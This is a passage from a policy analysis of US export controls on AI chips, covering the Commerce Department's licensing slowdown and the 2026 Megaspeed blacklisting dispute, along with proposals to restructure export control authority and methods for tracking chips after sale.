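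BIS imposed a little over $6.5 million in civil penalties that year, and nearly $5 million more in criminal fines. Its largest cases involve much larger sums. The disk-drive maker Seagate, for example, paid a $300 million penalty in 2023. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments now say export control fines are at a record, 18 times the level under Biden. That figure almost certainly doesn't refer to total fines, because Seagate paid its penalty under Biden, and 18 times that penalty would be more than $5 billion.

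The administration requested $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, up from $191 million in 2024. Congress granted a 23% increase, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg News investigation reprinted by TTNews. If measured from 2024, that brings the budget to about $235 million, which is roughly two-fifths of the increase the administration requested. Most of the new money is for enforcement. Licensing was a low priority even in the request, which would have added only 19 people to Export Administration, all technical staff to support investigations.

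### A smaller staff and slower licences

Meanwhile, the bureau's headcount fell by 101 people, or 19%, between 2024 and early 2026, according to Office of Personnel Management figures in the Bloomberg investigation. That implies a staff of about 430, though the administration had asked for 830 positions.

Bloomberg's reporters checked LinkedIn profiles and BIS's website and found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Unnamed sources said that at least 15 licensing officers had left and that the office for working with allies on export controls was empty. A person familiar with BIS's operations replied that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, and that the bureau aimed to add 100 people by July.

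How much licensing slowed is harder to establish, because the available figures cover different goods and periods.

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, all licences, fiscal 2023 | 38 days | Official annual report |
| Average time, all licences, 2025 | 62 days | Press report, repeated in a Senate letter |
| Average time, chip exports to allies, first half of 2025 | 76 days | Industry survey |
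| Applications processed, fiscal 2023 | Nearly 38,000 | Official annual report |
| Applications processed, fiscal 2025 | 30,500 | Official annual report |
| Change in licences processed, 2025 | Down about 25% | Press report, two unnamed people |

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, collected the 76-day figure from members such as Intel and AMD. It covers both older and advanced chips bound for countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain, so it is not an average for AI chips sold to China. A person familiar with BIS's operations pointed out that chips need a licence for those destinations only if they could be used in missiles or the customer is on a blacklist. The sales in the survey were therefore unusual, and comparing their 76 days with the 38-day average for all goods exaggerates the slowdown.

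During the survey period, shortly after the Trump administration took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing. Bloomberg found that the pause was still in effect in March 2025.

The 62-day figure is a better comparison. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used it in a letter of 29 July 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Kessler, citing the news site Politico in her footnotes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She took the count of 30,500 applications from BIS's annual report and calculated that it was 20% below the average for 2019 to 2023.

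BIS's defenders blamed the drop partly on a 43-day government shutdown and on a 15% fall in applications between 2024 and 2025. The shutdown began on 1 October 2025, the day after fiscal 2025 ended, so it cannot explain the official count. It could help explain the reported fall of about 25% if that figure covers the calendar year. The fall in applications explains more, but if applications fell by 15% and completed licences by 25%, BIS still completed about 12% fewer licences per application.

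Warren's letter described an even sharper slowdown in blacklisting. BIS had made 465 additions to the Entity List in 2023, about nine a week, but none between 9 October 2025 and the date of her letter. Reuters had reported in June that more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, had still not been added. Warren wrote in one passage that BIS had refused to add the companies, and in another that the Trump administration had blocked BIS from adding them.

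Rule-writing had also stalled. In an earlier letter, summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Warren argued that the lack of a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule had opened a gap in the controls at chip factories. Factories must apply the presumption to advanced chips, but it stops a shipment only if such chips need a licence for their destination. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, Warren wrote, unvetted intermediaries in third countries could again order chips from TSMC. Huawei had previously used a shell company this way to order potentially millions of chips.

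### The November 2026 dispute over Megaspeed

Until November 2026, most accounts of conflict over the Entity List came from unnamed officials. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed one such conflict on television. He said the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce did not immediately respond to Lotz.

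Under the committee's rules, Bessent's side should have been able to force a decision. The Trade Representative has no seat, but if the Treasury had taken part, it could have joined State and Defense to win a vote three to two. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had two of the four votes, and if Commerce and Energy had opposed them, the tie would have sent the case to the next level.

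Bessent did not say whether any department had filed a formal proposal. If one had, Commerce delayed the case either before or after the vote. His remark about the pen fits a delay in drafting, but it may have been a more general complaint that Commerce runs the process.

According to press reports, the resistance came from the top of the department. Rogelberg cites an Axios report that Lutnick had spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable and that Bessent had confronted him in the White House Situation Room. She also cites a *New York Times* account of a separate argument over Oracle's $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent. When officials discussed cancelling the deal, Kessler reportedly said that Lutnick objected because cancellation would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick also reportedly argued that tighter controls would worsen the trade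 war with China.

Two days after Bessent's interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule restricting the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy. Commerce may have wanted to disown a rule it disliked, or it may just have been recording who wrote it. Either way, the announcement shows that the White House can have officials outside Commerce write a rule that BIS then issues.

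Commerce gave its fullest public answer in a joint statement with the Justice Department on 16 November, which the departments presented as a correction of inaccurate reports. The statement mainly addressed a different accusation, that Commerce had stalled its own investigation of Megaspeed.

The *New York Times* and Bloomberg reported that the Megaspeed investigation stopped or was transferred after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Kessler (summarised in 吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). According to 黃, Commerce officials denied that any senior official had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. The Commerce and Justice Departments say Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation after the site inspection of June 2025.

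Both accounts could be partly true. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. An agency can have good reason to defer to a criminal case. The timeline still does not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for so long, since listing requires only a significant risk of diversion, and Nvidia itself had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

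Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed both complaints on the day of the joint statement. In the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she accused the Commerce Department of resisting the Treasury, State and Defense departments and of suspending its investigation after an approach from Nvidia. She based the second accusation on the same press reports.

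BIS filed the listing on 23 November, ten days after Bessent spoke. It also covered Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

### Conflicting duties, too few people or political direction

Critics often blame Commerce's conflicting duties to promote and control exports. Lutnick's reported defence of the Oracle deal fits this explanation well, because he was apparently weighing a security measure against a large chip sale.

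The conflict also takes up staff time. Export Administration, the unit that handles licences, also investigates whether imports threaten national security, which is the legal basis for many of Trump's tariffs. In fiscal 2025 it was working on eight such investigations, covering goods from timber to aircraft.

A commercial bias can help explain a reluctance to blacklist a large customer, but not why BIS's licensing slowed. A department that put exports first would have approved sales to Canada and Japan quickly. Instead, the slowdown delayed billions of dollars in exports by American companies, according to the semiconductor association.

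A staff shortage better fits the licensing delays, the heavy caseloads and the small number of officers abroad. Losing experienced licensing officers would slow reviews under any leadership, and the new enforcement money does little to replace them. But a shortage poorly explains why BIS stopped adding companies to the blacklist for more than nine months. A bureau that had lost a fifth of its staff might add 370 companies a year instead of 465, but it would not stop altogether. In the Megaspeed case, other departments were already asking for the listing, and BIS produced it within days of a public dispute.

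The halt in listings looks much more like political direction. It began in the month when Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. Under the truce, BIS also suspended a new rule extending the Entity List to companies partly owned by listed firms. China had cited that rule as part of its justification for restricting rare earth magnets. The timing does not prove that anyone ordered a freeze, but the suspension shows that the administration was willing to trade away export controls in negotiations with Beijing.

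Intervention by senior officials may also have slowed licensing. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Lutnick often demanded the final word. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, and Kessler's predecessors rarely intervened in individual cases. Under the regulations, the under secretary decides appeals but has no defined role before that.

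The person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman defended the "hands-on approach" and said rubber-stamping was over. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for part of Trump's first term, praised Kessler for replacing Biden's country-by-country chip caps with what she considered stricter case-by-case conditions.

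Most of the evidence about Kessler and Lutnick comes from anonymous sources, so how much they contributed to the licensing delays remains uncertain. The evidence for political direction of the blacklist is stronger because it comes from BIS's own record of listings and a cabinet secretary's public remarks. Pressure from above can also tighten controls. For example, in November BIS issued a rule written at the White House's direction and blacklisted Megaspeed eight days later.

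## Proposals to change which body decides

Commerce controls when a proposed blacklisting goes to a vote and when the result takes effect. Some members of Congress and former officials want to give that power to another body, or at least make it harder for Commerce to delay. Their proposals fall into five types, and the table shows who would hold each power.

| Design | Who licenses | Who blacklists | Who enforces | Who hears appeals |
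|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single export control agency | The new agency | The new agency | Its own agents, or existing investigators under one coordinator | A board of cabinet secretaries, then the President |
| Transfer to Defense, the Treasury or State | The chosen department | The chosen department, alone or with a committee | BIS's agents, if they move too | Whatever appeal bodies the law keeps, then the President |
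| Forced votes | BIS | The present committee, on a timetable Commerce cannot stretch | BIS | The present bodies |
| More experts and better procedures | BIS | The present committee | BIS, with more staff | The present bodies |
| Review by Congress | BIS, after Congress has had 30 days to object | The present committee | BIS | The present bodies, though Congress can also block a licence |

An invented case, loosely based on Megaspeed, helps to compare the proposals. State, Defense and the Treasury want to put a Singapore cloud company with no Chinese parent on the Entity List because they suspect it of sending chips to China. Commerce and Energy oppose the listing. The three departments would win a vote three to two, but Commerce can delay both the vote and the listing.

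### One agency for all export controls

The Obama administration made the best-known attempt to move export licensing into a single agency. In 2009 it began reviewing the export control system, in which State licensed weapons, Commerce licensed civilian goods with military uses, the Treasury ran sanctions and several agencies investigated violations. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, called this a "byzantine amalgam of authorities, roles, and missions" in April 2010. He proposed replacing it with one control list, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. The licensing agency would have been independent and overseen by a board of cabinet secretaries.

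The administration achieved part of this. It moved many less sensitive military parts from State's munitions list to Commerce's list, but kept both lists. It set up a centre in the Department of Homeland Security where investigators from different agencies can check whether they are pursuing the same target. State and Defense began sharing a licensing database, but the government never completed a single system for every agency. Creating the licensing agency required a new law, which Congress did not pass.

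Cordell Hull, who ran BIS as acting under secretary in 2019 and 2020, returned to the idea of a single licensing system in 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Hull (2023) asked the commission, which advises Congress, to request a study of such a system. He argued that China deliberately blends civilian and military technology, so it may no longer make sense for the United States to license them separately. The split also causes delays. In fiscal 2021, BIS worked with State on 226 requests to determine which department's rules covered a product, and such requests often take several months. But Hull said he had no well-formed view on whether a single system or agency was a good idea.

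In its 2025 annual report, the same commission went further and recommended that Congress create an "economic statecraft" body that would bring together BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and related offices at State and Defense.

Hull's argument has limited force for AI chips. Commerce alone already licenses them, so merging its control list with the State Department's would not speed up H200 applications. A merger with the Treasury's sanctions office would matter more, because the government could then decide in one place whether to cut a suspected smuggler off from American goods, the dollar or both.

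An agency could also be limited to AI chips and rented computing. It could put chip engineers, licensing officers and cloud specialists in one office, and it would be much easier to set up than a merger of four departments' functions. However, it would create a new boundary like those Hull complained about. Officials would have to decide whether networking equipment, high-speed memory and chipmaking machines belonged to the new agency or to BIS, and one smuggling network might trade in goods controlled by each.

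In the Singapore case, a single agency would not have to wait for an interdepartmental vote. If its head agreed with State, Defense and the Treasury, the listing could be ready within days. If its head agreed with Commerce, the other three departments would no longer have a vote and would have to take the matter to the board or the President. A board like the one the Obama administration planned would include the secretaries of the same departments, so the disagreement would continue there.

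### Moving the powers to another department

Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to move BIS's powers to the Defense Department. Defense already employs engineers who review export licences, and it has no mission to promote civilian exports. Under the bill, Defense would put the company in the Singapore case on the list, because it wants the company there.

Defense is not always the strictest department. A 2024 report by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes a dispute over an export to a company blacklisted for its role in repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense supported the sale, arguing that the technology was unrelated to the reason for the listing, and they prevailed over State's objection. If Defense had sole control, it could favor a company it wanted to protect, just as Commerce could in 2026.

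Moving enforcement out of BIS would also be awkward. According to the committee, BIS is the only export control agency in the world with its own enforcement authority. If its agents moved to Defense, a military department would be investigating civilian companies. If they moved to Homeland Security, they would lose their close link with BIS's licensing engineers.

The Treasury has more relevant experience, since it already investigates shell companies and freezes the assets of people and firms under sanctions. Its restrictions automatically cover any company at least half-owned by listed parties. Hull and the House committee wanted BIS to adopt a similar rule, because a listed Chinese company can otherwise keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not named.

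BIS issued such a rule in 2025, then suspended it under the trade truce with China. Treasury Secretary Bessent was a chief US negotiator in those talks, so Treasury would have faced the same pressure to give up the rule.

The State Department has long experience licensing weapons exports. It also manages relations with Singapore and Malaysia, so it has its own reasons to delay an embarrassing listing in either country.

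In December 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, threatened to take export controls away from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told CNN on 6 December that Commerce was to blame for advanced Nvidia chips reaching China, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator knifes Howard Lutnick with 'Titanic' jab* (2026). Kennedy cannot move the controls alone, because Congress would have to amend the Export Control Reform Act, which gives Commerce its licensing role.

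He also offered little evidence. A few days earlier he had claimed only "an appearance" that Commerce was failing to enforce the controls. Hanson (2026), in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*, noted that he had presented nothing specific to show that the department knowingly let chips through.

Carter (2026) reports in *Kennedy threatens to strip Lutnick of export controls over China chip scrutiny* that Kennedy also compared Lutnick unfavourably with Gina Raimondo, who ran Commerce under Biden. That comparison weakens the case for moving the powers, because if the same department was tougher under a different secretary, then the secretary and the President's policy matter more than the department. BIS's 465 additions to the Entity List in 2023, under Raimondo, support this view.

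Raimondo did not always act quickly, though. The House committee's Republicans first asked her to blacklist the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC in 2021, and BIS did so late in 2022. The committee complained that BIS had taken nearly two years to do something that needed "only the stroke of a pen". Commerce was therefore slow to list some companies before Lutnick, although the complete halt in listings began under him, in October 2025.

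Congress has moved export controls out of Commerce before. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration gave Commerce responsibility for licensing commercial satellites. After investigators found that American satellite companies had helped China with its rockets, Congress used the annual defence bill to return that responsibility to State in 1999. State applied much stricter rules, and American manufacturers complained of slow licences and lost sales. A European competitor then began selling satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. Congress reversed its decision in another defence bill, and responsibility for most commercial satellites returned to Commerce in 2014.

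The satellite episode shows that moving licensing authority to another body can change decisions, at least when stricter rules come with the move. It also shows how a foreign supplier can reduce the benefit. AI chips differ from satellites in this respect because the American lead is larger and the foreign direct product rule covers most advanced chips made abroad.

### Letting other departments force a vote

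The Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act would leave BIS in the Commerce Department but let other departments force a vote on a proposed listing. The House committee had complained in 2024 that only the Commerce chair could call a vote.

In the Singapore case, State, Defense and the Treasury would get a vote on listing the company and would win it. Commerce could appeal as far as the President, but each stage has a deadline. If the President decided against listing the company, he would have to tell his cabinet.

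However, if a law set a deadline for voting but not for publishing the result, Commerce could still cause delays by postponing publication.

Faster listings would also make mistakes harder to correct. Because removing a company takes a unanimous vote, the three departments could blacklist the Singapore company on weak evidence, and any one of them could then block its removal. Courts offer little protection because Congress exempted these decisions from the usual requirement that an agency show it has not acted arbitrarily. The House committee's staff knew of no Chinese company that had ever won a lawsuit against the government over a listing. A fair version of forced voting might therefore let a majority remove companies as well as add them.

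The House committee also proposed requiring the chair of the Operating Committee to accept a majority vote on every licence application. The chair decides most disputed applications alone, but already has to accept a majority vote on those for commercial communications satellites and certain jet-engine technology. The House committee published figures on how often the chair had gone against the majority.

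| Fiscal year | Applications sent to the Operating Committee | Decided without consensus | Decided against the majority | Appealed to the advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 19 | 26 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 23 | 18 |

The number of decisions made without consensus rose by 60%, and the report raised concerns that Commerce was abusing its position as both chair and member. But only 60 decisions in three years went against the majority, in a system that handles tens of thousands of applications. A majority rule would have reversed about 20 decisions a year. The figures do not show how many of the 60 were approvals, how valuable the goods were or whether any involved advanced chips. A single licence can cover 100,000 chips, so a few reversals could still be important.

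The departments could have appealed all 412 decisions made without consensus, but they appealed only 61. They may have thought most of the disputes too minor to appeal. The House committee's explanation is that five days is too short to prepare an appeal in a complicated case. Extending the deadline would be an easy way to test these explanations.

Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department export control analyst, proposed a stricter rule under which a majority vote to deny a licence would be final and a two-to-two tie would also mean denial. Any two of the four voting departments could then block a sale, and officials who supported the sale could not appeal. The rule would suit someone who wants far fewer sales to China, and it would change licensing policy as well as procedure.

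### More experts and better procedures

The BIS STRENGTH Act and a bill from Senators Kevin Cramer (R-ND) and Andy Kim (D-NJ) would instead keep the powers at BIS and give it more experts and better procedures.

The House committee found gaps in BIS's staffing and tools. A former official told committee staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during that official's tenure. BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. At one point, apparently only one BIS employee could operate the system for publishing new rules in the Federal Register. BIS must publish changes to the Entity List there, so that employee's absence could in principle have delayed every listing.

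BIS also carried out few inspections. Hull reported that it completed 1,030 end-use checks in fiscal 2021, when it handled 41,446 licences, or about one check for every 40 licences. More officers would allow more checks in most countries, but not necessarily in China. Under a 2004 agreement, American officials need the Chinese government's consent for each check, and the House committee found that they could wait more than 100 days. Between 2016 and 2021 they averaged 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 licences were active.

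Hull compared BIS to the Treasury's terrorism and financial intelligence office, which Congress expanded after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to meet a threat it had come to take seriously. He wanted similar investment in BIS, especially in data analysis. The House committee was more sceptical. It noted that Congress had given BIS $22.1 million for temporary staff after Russia invaded Ukraine, and said it had seen no improvement in the bureau's language and technical skills. It also reported that some former officials blamed BIS's failures on its culture more than on a lack of money or legal authority. It suggested raising extra funds by charging fees for some licences, such as those for sales to blacklisted companies.

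In the Singapore case, more experts would help if Commerce opposed the listing because the evidence was incomplete. A Mandarin-speaking analyst might trace the company's owners, and an engineer might calculate that its data centre could not power the servers it had bought. If Lutnick opposed the listing to protect a large sale or a trade deal, the experts would produce stronger evidence, but Commerce could still decline to act on it.

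Capacity also matters under every other design. Forced votes would require more investigations, and the congressional review described below would require several new certifications for each licence.

### Congress reviews licences itself

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales before they happen. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, shortly after Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, endorsed the bill and explained that Congress has used the same review process for arms sales since 1976.

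The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to companies whose parent company is based there. This would put the headquarters rule for those countries into law, so BIS could no longer drop it by changing a regulation. The bill also uses memory and interconnect bandwidth to define which chips are covered. As a result, it covers any chip at least as capable as the downgraded H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

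BIS would still review each application, in coordination with Defense, State and Energy. At least 30 days before approving one, it would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, with the quantity, the buyer and the licence conditions. It would also have to certify three things:

- The buyer does not and will not support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.
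- The sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- The sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power.

Congress could then stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The bill would speed up debate in both chambers, but a joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The President also has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, so if Congress took more than about 18 days to pass the resolution, he could hold it until the window closed.

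As of 2025, Congress had never blocked an arms sale with such a resolution. In 2019, both chambers passed resolutions against several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Lawmakers have had more influence before the formal notice, because administrations usually consult the committees' leaders first and often change or delay sales those leaders oppose. A similar custom could develop for chips, but the bill doesn't require it.

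The certifications might stop more sales than the vote would. Almost any large shipment to China narrows the American lead in computing power a little, so an official who read the third condition literally could hardly approve one. An official who wanted to approve the sale would call the effect negligible. The bill makes that harder to do quietly, because BIS must hand over the analysis behind each certification. The Director of National Intelligence can also attach an alternative assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI.

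The original bill also contained an immediate ban. It would have cancelled existing licences and required BIS to deny new ones until 14 days after the government sent Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could have ended the ban quickly or kept it in place indefinitely.

The bill would have loosened the rules for trusted American companies by letting them send chips to countries outside the six without a licence under BIS's main chip rules, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have had to pass annual audits, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and have no more than 10% of its ownership in the six countries.

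The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which then had 15 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act*. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his version into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The defence bill was a valuable place for it because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

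House and Senate leaders then negotiated a different version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described its main terms on 4 December, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

| | Original bill, December 2025 | Defence bill, as reported on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips banned outright | Every covered chip, including the H20 and H200 | Chips of the Blackwell class, one generation ahead of the H200 |
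| Length of the ban | Until 14 days after the strategy reaches Congress | At least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips | Congress has 30 days to block each licence | Congress has 30 days to block each licence |
| Chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad | A subject for the strategy | Restricted, under language backed by Senator Dave McCormick |

The negotiated ban covers fewer chips but is firmer, because the administration cannot end it early by writing a report. It also avoids the weakness of the 30-day review because it needs no further vote in Congress. For the H200, which is a large category, the review would be the main new safeguard. *Howard Lutnick's odds of being removed as Republican scrutiny intensifies* (Stanton, 2026) relays a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that Commerce had approved the sale of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, although far fewer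 had been delivered by August.

The negotiators released the final text on the evening of 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), it contained the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. None of the three acts was law as of 9 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the text was going to the House Rules Committee that day and then to both chambers for final votes, which Bloomberg expected within days.

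Opponents had tried to keep such measures out of the defence bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for a bill that did not harm the AI chip industry. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with the White House's support, to remove a related measure, the Gain AI Act. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill. Commercial pressure can therefore influence Congress as well as the Commerce Department, though lobbyists have to persuade many more people in Congress.

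The 30-day review would not apply in the Singapore case because the company has no Chinese parent, so the bill would not require notice to Congress when it bought chips. Even for a Chinese buyer, Congress could use the review to stop a sale that Commerce wanted, but not to make Commerce blacklist anyone. For that, lawmakers would have to rely on hearings and subpoenas, or pass a separate law.

### Whether consolidation would improve decisions

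Supporters of consolidation want one official to be responsible for the result. Commerce and the other departments can now blame each other for a slow decision, and outsiders rarely see who caused the delay. The Megaspeed dispute became public only because Bessent chose to discuss it on television. If a single agency made the decisions, it could not blame another department for delays, and Congress would know which official to summon.

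This benefit is real but smaller than it looks, because by late November 2026 Congress already knew which department had delayed the Megaspeed listing. As of 7 December, Lutnick was due to testify about the delay on 17 December. Knowing whom to blame also did not give Congress control. Trump said on 20 November that he still had confidence in Lutnick (Mollman, *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other'*), and the head of a new agency would need the President's confidence just as much.

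The argument about export promotion is stronger. Current and former officers told the House committee's staff that BIS struggles with its security mission because it belongs to a department designed to increase exports. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Nazak Nikakhtar, a former head of BIS, made similar criticisms. Most of these witnesses favoured tighter controls on China, so they were not neutral, but several had direct experience of the problem. Even so, the committee's recommendations concentrated on voting rules, stricter licensing policies and better information for Congress, and did not include moving BIS out of Commerce.

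Other countries' experience suggests that a single licensing body alone does not remove the conflict. Britain handles licences for weapons and dual-use goods through one joint unit, with staff from its trade, foreign and defence ministries. The unit is part of the Department for Business and Trade, which also promotes British exports. Germany's licensing office reports to its economics ministry. Both countries have simplified the process for exporters but kept a commercial department in charge, and customs does most of the enforcement in both. A single American agency would avoid the conflict only if Congress made it independent or put it in a department without a commercial mission.

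But a merger would also weaken the checks that departments now place on each other. In the Megaspeed case, the departments that wanted a listing were slow to prevail, but they had official standing to object, and Bessent had firsthand knowledge he could make public. If one agency had held all the powers and its head had shared Lutnick's reported views, a company trying to avoid the blacklist would have needed to persuade only one person. Concentrating the powers in one agency would also make it easier for a President to trade export controls for concessions from Beijing. Of the five designs, only forced voting would strengthen the existing checks.

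A merger would also take years. The usual cautionary example is the Department of Homeland Security, which combined all or part of 22 agencies in 2003. Congress's auditors put the department on their list of high-risk programmes that year, and parts of its management were still on it more than two decades later. Moving BIS would be far simpler because it is much smaller, but the move would come while the bureau was enforcing a new rule on remote access and, if the defence bill passes, setting up chip tracking and a new review process. Companies would also need to know which licences and guidance still applied. An unfinished change can cause a lot of confusion, as the half-repealed AI Diffusion Rule did.

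A new agency would inherit the same depleted licensing staff and overloaded investigators, though some would probably leave instead of moving. If the former officials who blame BIS's culture are right, that culture would move with the rest. Hull himself said that a single licensing body would work only with enough resources, intelligence and analysts, all of which Congress could give BIS without moving it.

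## Tracking chips by inspections, records and informants

Whichever department enforces the chip controls has to find out where chips go after the sale. Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten ways of doing this that the US government could introduce within about a year. One uses signals from the chip. The other nine rely on paperwork, visits and video. They need no change to the chip, so they would also work for chips already in data centres.

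| Method | Who would do it | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's site or private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer checks on the buyer | Seller or auditor | Medium | Little or none |
| Audits of the seller's buyer checks | Auditor and BIS | Medium | Little or none |
| Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | Auditor | Low | Little or none |
| Tracing shipping documents | Seller, auditor or BIS | Low | Little or none |
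| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | Extensive |
| Fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | Limited |
| Live video tour | BIS or auditor | Medium | Limited |
| Random requests to return a chip | BIS or auditor | High | Limited |
| Audits of rented computing | Cloud provider and auditor | Medium | Limited |

A high rating means even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade. Medium means a sophisticated smuggler could evade it, and low means a moderately funded one could. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results.

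They judged costs in the same way. On-site inspection takes a lot of labour, so they would reserve it for high-risk exports. They also think BIS is too small to do most of the work, even with the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal 2027. They would rely on sellers and BIS-accredited private auditors, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. Auditors paid by the companies they inspect may be tempted to overlook problems. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200s addresses a similar conflict by requiring testing laboratories to have no financial stake in the sale.

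### Checking the buyer

Sellers already collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and financial statements, and some compare these with the local business register. Avellar and Grunewald propose a closer check for sales that BIS considers high-risk. The seller would also ask for the buyer's ultimate owners, directors and large shareholders, the intended use, and the address where the chips will run. Its compliance staff or an auditor would look for links to blacklisted companies, probably with commercial software that maps corporate ownership. The seller would then send BIS a form stating that it had found no red flags, or explaining how it had resolved any it found.

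A software check on a buyer can show that nobody had found a link between the buyer and a restricted company by the day of the sale. It works best against careless buyers. A smuggler who registers a company in a local owner's name may leave nothing for the software to find, and the check cannot detect a resale six months later.

A seller can also check whether the buyer has enough power and cooling to run the servers it orders. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a buyer of 64 servers needs a building with about 650 kilowatts of spare power, plus cooling. But a well-funded smuggler can set up or buy a real cloud business that would plausibly need the chips, so Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checks on a buyer's line of business.

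Part of this work became compulsory on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. BIS can therefore examine many buyers in those countries itself before the chips leave.

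### Recording who owns each chip

To follow chips after the sale, BIS would need a register of serial numbers, owners and addresses. Its existing records, such as licence applications and export filings, show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it still has. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventories, but foreign data centres that BIS approves in advance under a special programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

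The manufacturer could make the first entry in the register, and each owner would then have to report reselling a chip, moving it to another building or disposing of it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that following chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

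A register contains only what owners claim, but BIS can compare those claims with other records. Two companies might register the same serial number, for example, or someone in Shenzhen might request a repair for a chip registered in Malaysia. A duty to report also makes a missing chip better evidence of a violation. If Megaspeed had been required to report every move, either the register would have shown where its roughly 50,000 missing GPUs were or the company would have been in breach.

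Current law covers some of these moves. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule applies to transfers within the five newly covered countries as well as exports to them, so a Malaysian company generally needs a licence to resell its chips to another Malaysian company. If the company only moves chips between two of its own buildings, the end user stays the same and it normally doesn't have to report the move. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit, with 30 days' notice, for exports of American AI chips.

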